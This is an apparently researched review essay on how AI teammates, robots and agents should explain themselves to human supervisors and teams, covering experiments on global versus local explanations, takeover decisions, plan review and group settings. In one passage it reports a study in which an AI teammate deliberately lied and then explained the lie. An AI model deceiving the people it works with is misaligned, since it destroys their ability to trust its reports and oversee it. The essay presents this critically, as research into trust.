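Distraction does not easily explain the lower scores. Several people in the text group did not notice the messages until the later games, and messages they never read should have distracted them little. Yet the text group averaged 113 points, slightly below the 116 of the group that heard every message. The gap between people with and without explanations may be due to chance, because the experiment was too small to detect medium-sized effects reliably. Most participants were also experienced gamers, so the result may not apply to novices.

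The spoken messages seem to have weakened people's bond with the AI. People who heard them rated the strength of that bond at 3.23 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.26 for those who read the messages and 4.65 for those given no explanation (p = .003). The researchers attribute this to the AI's tendency to announce one subtask and then switch to another. One participant who read the messages complained that it "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B or C". A change of plan may be harder to ignore when the AI has announced the plan aloud, although a poor synthetic voice could also have lowered the ratings. The result needs replicating, because the shorter conference version by Fernandes and Sardinha reported no significant effects on any of these ratings.

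This problem does not arise in the same way with the Minecraft helper, which finished one job before choosing another. A status explanation helps coordination only if the status lasts long enough for the other player to act on it. Some participants in the Overcooked experiment wanted to know what the AI would do after its next subtask, and one wanted to agree on a division of labour. The AI had no plan beyond the current step, so it could not have told them, however its explanations were worded or timed.

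However, forecasting an agent's behaviour can help. Fernandes and Sardinha describe an earlier Overcooked study in which displaying a separate model's predictions of the agent's next few actions improved coordination. They also cite a study in which people preferred an AI teammate that volunteered information, but found too much of it distracting, especially once the team had settled into a routine. The right amount of information probably also depends on how much the AI decides by itself and, in a larger team, on which members need it.

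Explanations may improve people's experience of teamwork more than the team's performance. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) reports that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals made people see the work as more collaborative without improving performance. Team scores may also be a poor measure of coordination. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) found that high scores in earlier human-AI teams typically came from the AI acting independently. If an AI can earn most of the points alone, even an excellent explanation can raise the score only a little. They propose letting people change the AI's policy as well as inspect it.

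### Explaining a surprise

A teammate that stays silent most of the time still has to explain itself when it does something unexpected. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked people what they would want from a robot that helps clean a kitchen. People wanted explanations in surprising situations, and preferred short ones that gave the intention behind the confusing action and the circumstances that led to it. These are local explanations, and someone who is also busy cleaning can follow them with little effort.

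Even a clear explanation can reduce people's trust in an AI teammate. In *I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain* (2024), Rui Zhang, Christopher Flathmann and colleagues describe an online experiment with 156 people about teammates who explain one surprising action. People trusted an AI more when it explained why it had disobeyed an order, but less when it explained why it had lied.

One possible reason is that explaining disobedience can show that the AI was still pursuing the team's goal. For example, the rescue robot might refuse to enter a room because the floor was about to collapse. Explaining a lie, however, confirms that the AI deliberately deceived its teammate, and gives the teammate reason to doubt the explanation and whatever the AI says next. Lower trust may be the right response to a lie, so this does not mean the AI should have withheld the explanation.

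### Leaving the explanation until afterwards

Another way to keep explanations from taking attention away from the task is to give them when nobody has to act. Menkes and colleagues favour explaining the AI before the task. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing it afterwards. The idea comes from military and medical teams, which review a mission or training exercise to work out what went wrong and why.

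Their tool replays a Minecraft building session from the person's and the AI's viewpoints side by side and marks the AI's decisions on the timeline. The person can pause the replay and question the language model GPT-4, which has a log of the session and a description of the AI's policy. If the AI kept chopping wood when the person already had enough, for example, the person could ask which phase of its decision tree the AI was in and learn how to work with that policy next time. A question about one action can thus teach the person about the AI's overall behaviour.

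Gu and colleagues have proposed an experiment with the tool but have not reported results. They plan to have people build three houses, with or without a review after each, and to introduce errors into the AI's behaviour to test whether people can identify them. They also note that language models in earlier studies explained robots' logs clearly but not always accurately. A person reviewing a session can check what the AI did in the replay, but the language model's explanation of why the AI did it is harder to check.

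The closest evidence so far comes from *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 66 people supervised two self-driving vehicles on two simulated search missions. They took over driving when a vehicle got stuck and corrected it when it marked the wrong object. Between the missions, each person reviewed four incidents from the first. One group watched a replay with colours that showed the hazards and whether each vehicle was driving itself. Another group watched an ordinary screen recording, and the third only heard the experimenter describe what had happened.

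Performance improved from the first mission to the second (p < .001), but by similar amounts in the three groups: 24% with the coloured replay, 16% with the recording and 20% with the spoken review (p = .37). The researchers also paused each mission five times to test awareness at all three levels. Average scores rose from 22 to 24 out of 30, a borderline result (p = .05). Scores improved by 19% with the coloured replay and 20% with the spoken review, so the extra information about the vehicles gave no clear advantage.

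The coloured replay may have helped the 28 people whose awareness was below average on the first mission. Their scores rose by 72% with the replay, 42% with the spoken review and 22% with the recording, but these differences were not significant (p = .10). Every participant had some form of review, so practice alone could explain the overall improvement. The replay explained particular incidents rather than the vehicles' general policy, so the study doesn't show whether a global explanation would work better after a task than it did for the people trying to build a house.

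## Supervising an AI and dividing decisions with it

The people who built a house in Minecraft chose only their own next job, because they could not give the AI orders. A supervisor also has to choose whether they or the AI will make the next decision. The operator of the rescue robot might take over the controls, answer a question the robot has left to them, or approve a plan before the robot carries it out. An explanation is useful here if it helps the operator judge when to let the robot decide.

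### Taking over from an agent that is about to fail

In the takeover task that Menkes and colleagues study, let c be the cost of taking over and h the number of steps it lasts. Ignoring any later takeovers, it is worth stepping in at situation s when

V<sub>person</sub>(s) − c > V<sub>agent</sub>(s)

V<sub>agent</sub>(s) is the total reward expected if the agent carries on, and V<sub>person</sub>(s) is the reward expected if the person acts for h steps and then hands back control. Suppose the rescue robot is approaching a cracked staircase, where the expected reward is 3 if it continues by itself and 9 if the operator takes over. Taking over carries a penalty of 4, so the operator gains 2 by stepping in. In an ordinary corridor, where the expected rewards are 7 and 8, stepping in would lose 3 after the same penalty.

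This task favours global knowledge because the operator has to estimate how well the robot will do over its next several actions. An explanation of its latest action may also come too late, since the robot can explain why it climbed the staircase only after it has started climbing. An operator who already knows that the robot handles staircases badly can act sooner.

Menkes and colleagues looked for policy summaries that teach people this kind of thing. To score a candidate summary, they trained a simple model to copy the agent from the episodes in that summary alone, then tested the copy on other episodes:

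score = (1/n) Σ log P(a | s)

P(a | s) is the probability the copy gave to a, the action the agent took in situation s, and n is the number of situations tested. If the copy gives 90% to the agent's action in each of two situations, the score is −0.11. If it gives 90% in one and 20% in the other, the score is −0.86, so omitting part of the agent's behaviour from a summary lowers the score sharply.

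They tested the method with 160 people and a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a motorway. In the leftmost lane it followed a crude policy of only speeding up or only slowing down. Participants watched a five-episode summary with either a high or a low score, then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. Only five of the pairs had a right answer. People who saw the high-scoring summary did better on these five (p = .02) and more often recognised that the car needed help in the left lane.

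The result shows that the choice of episodes matters, but the study did not compare summaries with local explanations or with no explanation. The fault was also a general one, which a summary can reveal. A summary made the day before would not reveal a new fault, such as soot on a lens. Participants also had to pick one scene from each pair, so the study did not test a real supervisor's main difficulty, which is taking over neither too often nor too rarely.

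A pilot study also found that people who saw a collision in a summary tended to expect collisions from that agent, regardless of its speed or how it changed lanes. The summary that best trains a program to copy the agent may therefore not be the best one for people, who give a crash more weight than the program does.

### A robot that hands back sensitive decisions

The AI can also be the one to decide when a person should step in. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a doctoral dissertation from Delft, describes a simulated firefighting robot that makes less sensitive decisions itself and hands over the most morally sensitive ones. With advice from the Rotterdam fire brigade, Verhagen had 54 people rate the sensitivity of various situations, and fitted formulas to predict their ratings. When the robot finds a critically injured victim and someone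 has to decide whether to send in a firefighter, the formula is

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

M is the predicted sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 6. R is the number of minutes the building can burn before it collapses. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety limit and 0 if above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. The robot hands the decision to the person if M exceeds a threshold. The person can also take any decision from the robot, or give one back.

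For example, if a victim is far from the source of the fire in a building above the temperature limit, M is 4.97 with 30 minutes left and 3.47 with 60 minutes left. If the threshold is 4.2, which is about where the people surveyed became uncomfortable with a machine deciding, the robot hands over the decision at 30 minutes and makes it itself at 60.

*Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that Verhagen co-supervised, compared local and global explanations of how such a robot divides decisions. Forty people, 20 in each group, worked with the robot to rescue victims from a burning building with 14 offices. One group saw local explanations, which showed how much each feature, such as the temperature, contributed to the situation's predicted sensitivity. The other group read global explanations in the form of general rules,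 for example that when several people are involved and the temperature is near the limit, the sensitivity exceeds the threshold in 100% of cases.

The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four main measures. The statistical test compares each person in one group with each person in the other, which makes 400 pairs, so its results also show which way the scores leaned:

| Measure | p | Share of pairs in which the person with general rules scored higher (ties count half) |
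|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability | .42 | 58% |
| Trust in the robot's morality | .32 | 59% |
| Satisfaction with the explanations | .50 | 56% |
| Rate of taking decisions from the robot | .33 | 42% |

Pandeva takes this to suggest that the two kinds of explanation are about equally effective. But a high p-value means only that such results would not be surprising if there were no difference, and they might not be surprising if there were a moderate difference either. For satisfaction, where 50% would mean no difference, a rough calculation puts the true share anywhere from just under 40% to about 75%. A study with 20 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

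To show that the explanations work equally well, a researcher would have to decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter, then show that the real difference is smaller. That would take many more people. Pandeva acknowledges that the small sample may have hidden a real difference. The study also had no group without explanations, so the high ratings in both groups do not show that either kind helped.

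### A rule that usually pointed the other way

The design also made a difference hard to find, because the "global" messages contained a lot of local detail. Each message included the type of victim or the current state of the operation, the predicted sensitivity of that case, and whether that sensitivity was above the threshold, followed by a general rule that fitted the case. Both groups therefore received a local explanation. The main difference was whether it came with a display of contributions or a general sentence, so format changed along with level.

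Some of the rules were also poor reasons for what the robot did. For example, when the robot asked the person to decide about a rescue, it could add that the sensitivity is above the threshold in 30.77% of cases with a large distance and a high temperature. In the other 69.23%, the robot would have made the decision itself, so a careful reader might wonder why it was asking. Pandeva calculated these percentages by trying out the possible values of each feature, so they do not measure how often such situations arise in fires.

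Verhagen's formula suggests that this rule left out the time remaining before the building collapses, which is the only thing that can change the result once the distance and temperature are fixed. With a large distance and a high temperature, M is above 4.2 when less than about 45 minutes remain, and 45 minutes is 30% of the 150-minute range. If Pandeva's robot used the same formula and threshold, a rule that mentioned the 45 minutes would have held every time, and people would have known when to expect the next request. The experiment was therefore a weak test of what a good global explanation could do.

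Pandeva suggests that the ratings may also have been similar because the robot behaved capably and consistently in both groups, which earned people's trust regardless of how it explained itself. Pandeva also cites earlier research in which people under stress seldom read explanations of moral decisions. If that happened here, the wording of the rules made little difference.

### Explaining the possible consequences

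Verhagen reports a larger experiment with this type of robot, which appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2025. Each of 72 people worked with two versions of the robot. One had a threshold of 3.5 and handed over 71% of the decisions. The other had a threshold of 5.0 and handed over only 19%. Participants were also divided into three groups according to what came with the robot's messages:

- nothing extra
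- a chart of how much each feature contributed to the sensitivity
- the possible good and bad consequences of each option

All of these explanations were local. They made no significant difference to trust, but people who saw the consequences overrode the robot's division of decisions more often than either of the other groups (both p < .05), mostly by taking decisions for themselves. With the more autonomous robot, they did so increasingly often once the predicted sensitivity passed about 4.1. The other two groups showed no such rise.

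A likely reason is that the consequences gave operators an obvious reason to want to make the decision themselves, for example that a firefighter could be trapped. The charts only explained the robot's calculation, for example that the temperature added half a point to a score. One participant who received no extra information reported not understanding how the robot calculated the sensitivity, and judged each case without it.

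However, the association between the type of explanation and people's interventions was weak (Cramér's V of 0.086, on a scale from 0 to 1). It is also unclear whether the extra interventions were an improvement. Verhagen interprets them as people taking more moral responsibility, but there is no agreement on which decisions a person should make. Most participants rescued every victim, and the explanations did not significantly affect how many they saved. Verhagen's own standard is that a person should make any decision rated 4.2 or higher, but people took back only 27% of such decisions from the more autonomous robot.

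Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the two robots, although one handed over nearly four times as many decisions as the other. Of those who noticed, 22 preferred the robot that handed over more, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. These explanations of individual decisions left many people unaware of the difference in policy, unlike the bar charts in the experiments by Septon and colleagues. A sentence giving each robot's threshold might have made the difference obvious, and Verhagen suggests adding global explanations in future work.

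Another result also suggests that people needed to know more about the robot. Verhagen scored each person's "meaningful human control", the degree to which they were really in charge and able to take responsibility, as the lowest of five measures:

control = min(felt control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the robot, correct interventions, sense of responsibility)

The score is the lowest of five measures, so a person who does well on four and badly on one gets a low score. Understanding of the robot, which Verhagen tested by pausing the game to ask questions, was most often the lowest measure (39% of the time). People had significantly more control over the robot that handed over more decisions, but their control did not differ significantly between the three types of explanation (p = .17).

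A later chapter of the dissertation divides decisions differently, using a real robot. The robot proposes three destinations and explains them, and the operator chooses one instead of steering by remote control. The four people who tried the system in person liked it, but 26 people who only watched videos rated it worse than remote control for workload, situation awareness and usability. Four people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the study compared whole systems rather than explanations. Still, the difference in ratings is a reason for caution about preferences that people form by watching an AI they have never supervised.

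### Asking permission and explaining more

In the first study in *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024), 44 people connected the cables of a simulated computer network while an AI teammate, really a researcher following a script, configured the devices. For some participants the AI asked permission before each action, and for the rest it announced what it would do and went ahead. Everyone did the task twice. In one round the AI reported only when it started and finished a job, and in the other it also showed the commands it used and explained why.

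When the AI explained more, people rated it slightly lower for trust (1.77 against 1.96 on a five-point scale, p = .04) and competence (1.67 against 1.84, p = .02). Whether the AI asked for permission made no significant difference to either rating. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that frequent messages interrupt people's work and make the AI seem less independent. The interruption is plausible, since explanations also slowed down the expert players in Minecraft. But both versions of the AI described individual actions, so the result does not show whether people prefer global or local explanations.

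All of these averages are below 2, which is also odd. According to the article, 1 meant "strongly disagree" and 5 meant "strongly agree", and one of the statements was that people could trust the AI to complete its tasks. Taken literally, the ratings mean that people distrusted both versions, even though a researcher was playing the AI from a script refined in pilot sessions.

The ratings may be low because the answers were coded the other way round, with 1 for "strongly agree". If so, the trust ratings on the stated scale would be 4.23 with more explanation and 4.04 with less, so people would have trusted the AI more when it explained more. The article does not explain the low ratings. It also states that people found the more autonomous AI significantly more competent, but its own test showed no significant difference (p = .23). Unless the original data confirm the stated coding, the study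 is poor evidence that explaining more reduces trust.

Only 14% of participants asked the AI for any further explanation, a finding that does not depend on the scale. Most participants had experience in information technology and the task was easy, so they may have had little need to ask.

### Reviewing a whole plan or each step

Supervisors of language-model agents face a similar choice between checking the agent's overall plan and checking each action as it comes up. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied both by having 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card, setting an alarm and booking flights. The agent first wrote a plan, then carried it out one step at a time. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent began, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

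He and colleagues argue that a plan gives people a "global understanding" of how the agent will do the task. But a plan is narrower than a global explanation because it covers only one task. A plan for repaying a credit card shows how the agent will do all of that task, but not how it would book a flight. The study also varied both what people saw and what they could change, so it bears on levels of explanation only by analogy.

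Plan review and action approval are suited to different mistakes. The agent turned each main step of its plan into exactly one action, so it could omit an action when a step needed two. A person editing the plan could fix this by splitting the step. The omission would be easy to overlook when approving actions one at a time, because each action shown would look reasonable. But a wrong amount or card number may be easiest to catch when the payment is on the screen awaiting approval.

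People who took part in planning and execution could improve results by repairing faulty plans and correcting wrong actions. In some tasks, though, their edits made the plan worse. Taking part also required considerable mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. He and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the kind of review to the task and the user.

Reviewing the agent's work did not make people's trust more accurate. The researchers counted trust in a plan as accurate if the person trusted a plan with the highest quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating, and they judged trust in the execution by whether its result was correct. They suspect that people trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plans looked plausible. A plan can make sense at every step and still leave something out, and noticing this requires comparing it with the original request.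 *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), the dissertation that includes this study, reports that explanations by analogy and chat interfaces for discussing an AI's advice may make people overestimate how well they understand the AI, which can lead to overreliance.

The study cannot separate the effects of risk and faulty plans on how people reviewed the tasks, because all three tasks that people considered risky came with imperfect plans and all three low-risk tasks came with correct ones. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, and current agents make far fewer planning mistakes. Reviewers now have less to correct, but they may also find the remaining mistakes harder to catch, because people who have approved many good plans in a row are likely to read the next one less carefully.

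## Teams with several people

When several people work with one AI, it matters who sees an explanation as well as whether it is global or local. Suppose the rescue robot turns back from the east staircase because a step moved under its weight. If the reason appears only on the structural engineer's tablet, the search leader may assume the robot was low on battery and send the medic up the same stairs. If it appears on a screen the whole team is watching, everyone can avoid the staircase.

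If each person received a private copy instead, the medic would know about the staircase but not whether the leader did, and might have to radio to check before changing the plan. With a shared screen, each person knows about the staircase and knows that the others know. This common knowledge lets people coordinate without discussing every step. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* that an AI's output can become common ground when people can respond to it and recognise each other's responses. A message that scrolls past while the medic is treating someone does not meet this condition.

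Sharing also has drawbacks. Everybody has to look at information that perhaps only one of them needs, and a record that helps colleagues keep track of each other can be used for surveillance if managers can see it.

### One robot and three different questions

Suppose the team consists of a leader, a structural engineer and a newcomer learning to operate the robot. Each has a different question about the staircase (the details are invented).

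| Person | Question | Useful answer | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Which areas will the robot leave for people to search? | "It does not climb stairs that move." | Global |
| Structural engineer | What did it measure on this staircase? | "The third step sank 4 cm under a load of 30 kg." | Local |
| Newcomer | Does it always turn back like that? | The rule about stairs, with this staircase as an example | Global, with a local example |

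The leader needs the rule to decide where to send people. The engineer can judge the staircase from the measurement, and may decide that it is safe for a person after all. The newcomer has no mental model of the robot yet, and a rule is easier to learn with an example.

People's needs also change with the task and with experience. If the leader has to approve sending the robot across a cracked floor, they need a local explanation of that proposal. After a few weeks, the newcomer will know the rule and mostly ask about surprises.

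All three need to know at once that the staircase is out of use, so that message belongs on the shared screen. The measurement can stay on the engineer's tablet, and the newcomer can study the rule before the next search.

### What people ask for when they imagine an AI teammate

Hauptman and colleagues ran an experiment in which each participant worked alone with an AI, then invited 12 of the participants to two online design sessions. The participants imagined working on a university's IT help team with an AI that reconfigures devices on the campus network. The AI would handle the start of an incident almost independently, then give people more control. The groups discussed what the AI should explain, how and when.

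In both sessions, people said it was more important for the AI to explain the logic behind its decisions than to list its tasks. They wanted to see the data it had used, the steps in its reasoning and how confident it was. Their comments were mostly about how the AI reached a particular decision, although "decision logic" sounds like a global explanation. They wanted more detail than a status explanation gives, but did not compare this with an account of the AI's overall policy.

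Some of the participants' requests make sense only for a team. They wanted the AI to use words that everyone understood the same way. One participant gave the example of a "computer security survey", which a computer scientist would take to mean an examination and a psychologist would take to mean a questionnaire. They also wanted explanations to arrive through channels the team already used, such as its ticketing system, so that the AI's work would be recorded alongside everyone else's. Another participant wanted the AI to describe the situation well enough for people to analyse it themselves.

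Participants wanted more explanation for riskier and more complex actions, and less once the team had heard the same explanation before. New members and new tasks would call for more. Almost everyone rejected simply tying the amount of explanation to the AI's level of autonomy. But they wanted more *written* explanation when the AI acted more independently, so that the team could later reconstruct what had gone wrong. These wishes are compatible, because nobody has to read a written record during the incident. The record can also help people who were not there, including a leader who has to answer for what the AI did.

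The sessions are a good source of ideas but weak evidence of what teams need. The 12 volunteers described an imaginary team, and people may ask for more in a discussion than they would use at work. Few participants in the earlier experiment asked the AI to explain more.

### What people need from the AI they already use

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people about AI systems they used in their jobs. Six were doctors whose AI suggested diagnoses or flagged abnormalities. Experienced doctors wanted brief signals that could quickly support or challenge their own judgement, and detailed explanations hindered them, while trainees needed fuller reasons to learn from. The systems showed everyone the same output. One radiologist thought this was a mistake and sketched separate designs for experts and trainees.

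This finding concerns the length of explanations more than their level, and it comes from a few doctors' recollections rather than a test of both versions. It also differs from the Minecraft experiment, in which slower players did best with a short phrase. Both results can be right, since a trainee studying a scan has more time to read than a player building a house.

The five finance workers, by contrast, had to explain an automated system's loan decisions to customers. They wanted explanations they could pass on, such as what had counted against the customer and what change might lead to a different result. These are local explanations, but the customer needs them more than the worker who reads them first. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations and had no idea why only one of them got a loan. A separate reason for each decision might have left the officer just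 as puzzled, whereas a rule covering both cases could have shown the relevant difference between them.

The interviews with people whose work an AI directed provide the clearest case for global explanations. One worker at a chain asked why the scheduling system always seemed to put the same colleague at the bar. Explaining one day's assignment would not show whether the system shared out the good jobs fairly. Lee and colleagues conclude that these workers needed to see the criteria for allocating work and the pattern of assignments over time. This reason for wanting a global explanation arises only in a group, because a job given to one person is unavailable to the others.

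The same worker missed talking to managers and colleagues, which happened much less after the system arrived. Before then, people could ask each other why they had been given a task and negotiate exceptions. An AI that explains itself privately to each worker could provide the reasons without bringing back these conversations.

### A briefing for the person in charge

In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh tested whether a leader makes better decisions with general information about the AI agents on the team. Their 2025 experiment had 80 participants, but each led two agents with no other people on the team, so it shows how a leader might use a global explanation but not how several people would share one.

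The leader had to place food and a generator on a map of a city after a storm. One agent suggested where to put the food and the other where to put the generator, and each was right half the time. Each agent also gave the leader a map that combined flooded areas with no-go areas. For half of the leaders, the two maps could conflict. Before the main task, half of the leaders in each condition learned how the agents processed information and how this could lead to errors.

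Briefed leaders decided faster, opened fewer sources of information and accepted more of the agents' suggestions. They were no better or worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones. When the agents' maps matched, the briefing did not significantly affect the quality of decisions (p = .84). When the maps could conflict, briefed leaders made worse decisions on average (p < .01), although they found the work less demanding. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the briefing gave leaders an "illusion of understanding" at first, while those without it noticed the inconsistencies and became more vigilant.

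They also argue that the briefing helps over time. With conflicting maps, briefed leaders improved by 1.03 points per task over the 12 tasks (p < .05), while the others improved by 0.57 points, which was not significant (p = .14). But this does not show that briefed leaders improved faster. The difference between the two rates is 0.46 points. If the reported uncertainty of 0.4 for each rate is a standard error, the standard error of the difference is

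√(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57

The difference is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The more reliable finding is that a general briefing saved leaders effort, partly because they checked less.

### Groups that must agree on a decision

Other people in a group could in principle catch what a leader misses. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, tested this by comparing 92 groups of two or three people with 93 individuals. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They saw each defendant's details and a prediction by COMPAS, a commercial program that many US states have used to assess this risk. The groups discussed each case in an online chat and had to agree.

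| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Made the correct decision | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI significantly more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but were not significantly more accurate (p = .45). The AI was right in only about 57% of the cases, so groups lost most of what they gained from its correct predictions when it was wrong. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same rates of agreement would have made groups correct in 72% of cases and individuals in 61%. The groups' readiness to follow the AI is therefore a problem mainly when the AI is often wrong, either overall or on a particular kind of case.

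Judging from the chat logs, this seems to have happened because some groups began with the AI's prediction and others used it to settle disagreements. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". The shared prediction gave people a common reference point, which helped them agree more than it helped them decide correctly. Groups whose members had judged defendants in more varied ways beforehand relied less on the AI, but they were no more accurate.

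The participants saw no explanations, so the experiment does not show which level would have helped. It does show that discussion did not make up for the lack of explanations. Chiang and colleagues asked people how much each detail about a defendant influenced the AI, and compared their answers with its actual behaviour. The correlation averaged only 0.10 in groups and 0.05 among individuals, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .34). A global explanation could have taught them which details mattered, while a local one could have given them something specific to dispute in each case or made the tiebreaker more persuasive.

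Another kind of AI has to combine what the members of a group want. Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, studied explanations of systems that choose a restaurant for five friends. The choice depends on the rule for combining their ratings, as this invented example shows:

| Restaurant | Ratings by the five friends | Total | Lowest rating | Ratings above 3 |
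|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 3, 2 | **20** | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 4, 3 | 16 | **3** | 1 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 17 | 1 | **4** |

A rule that maximises the total chooses A. "Least misery", which maximises the lowest rating, chooses B. "Approval voting", which counts the ratings above a threshold, chooses C.

The experiment had 271 participants, and each saw recommendations based on one of these rules. One group saw only the friends' ratings and the recommendation. Another also read a one-sentence explanation, for example that the restaurant had the highest total rating, and a third saw both the sentence and a bar chart. Participants then predicted recommendations for new groups of friends, worked out what would change a recommendation, and looked for errors.

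Explanations did not significantly improve people's scores (p = .23) or their feeling of understanding (p = .10), but the choice of rule affected both (p = .018 and p = .002). People scored higher with least misery than with approval voting, and felt they understood the total rule better than approval voting. So a designer who wants a group to understand its recommendations may do better to choose a simpler rule than to explain a complicated one.

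The explanations may have added little because people had already seen six examples with all the ratings and could work out the rule from those. The sentence also mixed the two levels of explanation, justifying one recommendation by naming the general rule. The friends were fictional, and each participant judged the recommendations alone with nothing at stake, so the experiment did not test whether a real group would accept a choice more readily after a shared explanation. In a real group, a chart of everyone's ratings would also reveal who had objected to the favourite, which some people might prefer to keep private.

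Differences in power make it even harder to choose between public and private messages. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, ran discussions in 24 groups, each with three "senior" members and one "junior". When an AI posted counterarguments for everyone to read, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another version, the junior could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded and posted them as its own. Juniors then participated more but felt less psychologically safe. These messages were arguments, not explanations of the AI, but the result is a reason to test whether private channels make it easier for newcomers to admit confusion, rather than assume that they do.

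### Findings about one person under a team label

Much of the research on "human-AI teams" has only one human in each team. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 experiments that used the term. In 34 of them, one person worked with one AI. The next most common arrangement, two people with one AI, appeared in only seven.

Shi and colleagues audited how studies describe their results. They read 86 papers in full, including 27 on one person with one AI and 23 on teams of several people who worked as peers. Fourteen of the 27 papers on one person and 20 of the 23 on teams used at least one team-level term, such as "teamwork" or "coordination", to describe their outcomes or claims. For example, in one experiment on "human-AI collaboration", endoscopists reviewed videos with AI support. The experiment provides evidence about how a doctor uses advice, but not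 about how doctors coordinate. In another study, doctors and nurses worked with an AI in simulated four-person intensive care teams, so the researchers could observe whether people spoke up and drew on each other's knowledge.

The researchers chose the 86 papers to cover a variety of arrangements, not to represent the field, and "collaboration" can fairly describe one person working with an AI, so the figure of 14 out of 27 does not mean that half of such studies make false claims. Their method also could not distinguish outcomes that a paper measured from those it only mentioned. But a reader searching for evidence on "team trust" could easily find studies of one person's trust in a machine, which may rise while trust between colleagues stays the same or falls.

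The audit's most important finding for explanations is that only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output, such as whether it was private or shared. Most of the others reported only that the AI was visible. Without knowing who saw the output, readers can't tell whether an explanation informed one person or gave the whole team information they could use to coordinate.

A limited search of research from 2025 onwards found no experiment that randomly assigned teams of several people to global or local explanations. The levels in the staircase example are therefore inferred from interviews, studies of individuals and how common knowledge works. The same is true of the suggestion that urgent local facts belong on a shared screen while general rules can go to whoever needs to learn them.

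An experiment to test these ideas would have to vary the audience as well as the level, because a shared local explanation might help a team more than a private global one. It would also need many teams, since people who work together influence each other's answers. With teams of m people and a correlation of ρ between teammates' answers, n participants provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

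independent people when whole teams receive different explanations. If ρ were 0.3, 96 people in teams of four would count as only about 51.

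## Teams with several AI agents

Suppose a drone and a second ground robot join the robot searching the building. An explanation can still cover one action or a whole policy, but it can now also cover one robot or the whole team.

| | One action | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | "The drone left room 12 because its heat camera registered nobody there." | "The drone goes to the strongest heat or sound reading first." |
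| The team | "Both ground robots went to the stairwell because the beam is too heavy for one." | "The drone looks for survivors, the nearest ground robot goes to each one, and the other helps with heavy lifting." |

Explaining each robot separately is not enough to explain the team's behaviour. Going to the strongest reading first is a sensible policy for one robot, but three robots that follow it will crowd into the same room. An operator who reads the three policies one at a time could easily miss this.

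Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, surveyed 26 experts on robot swarms, large groups of robots that coordinate through local interactions. They asked what the experts would want to know if a swarm of rescue drones suddenly stopped or failed to find all the casualties. The most common questions were about agreement within the swarm, such as how many robots had detected a casualty (18 mentions). Next came questions about the swarm's route (14) and how it divided the work (8). Explaining one drone's action would answer few of these. However, the experts were responding to imagined failures, and most were researchers, lecturers or PhD students.

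With a large swarm, operators may do better without seeing each robot. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared two displays for supervising four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group had to choose the best site it could find. One display showed every drone, and the other summarised each group's state and the support for each site. Operators performed better with the group display, and their individual abilities mattered less. But the 28 operators who used one display came from a different university than the 28 who used the other, so the displays may not fully explain the difference. Both displays also showed what the drones were doing rather than why.

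### Summarising a joint policy

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to summarise a joint policy, which chooses actions for all the agents together. The main difficulty is size. Six yes-or-no facts about each of three robots, such as whether it has detected the victim, allow 2<sup>18</sup> = 262,144 combinations, and every extra robot multiplies that number by 64. The method has four steps:

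1. A user lists the facts that matter for the mission.
2. A program runs the trained agents and records how often each combination of facts leads to each other one. In an example with a drone and two ground robots, the team reached only 63 combinations, with 577 transitions between them.
3. The program finds the most probable path from the start to the end of the mission. It gives each transition a length of −log T, where T is the transition's probability, and looks for the shortest path. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For example, transitions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 have lengths of 0.11 and 0.22, and the total of 0.33 corresponds to a probability of 0.72.
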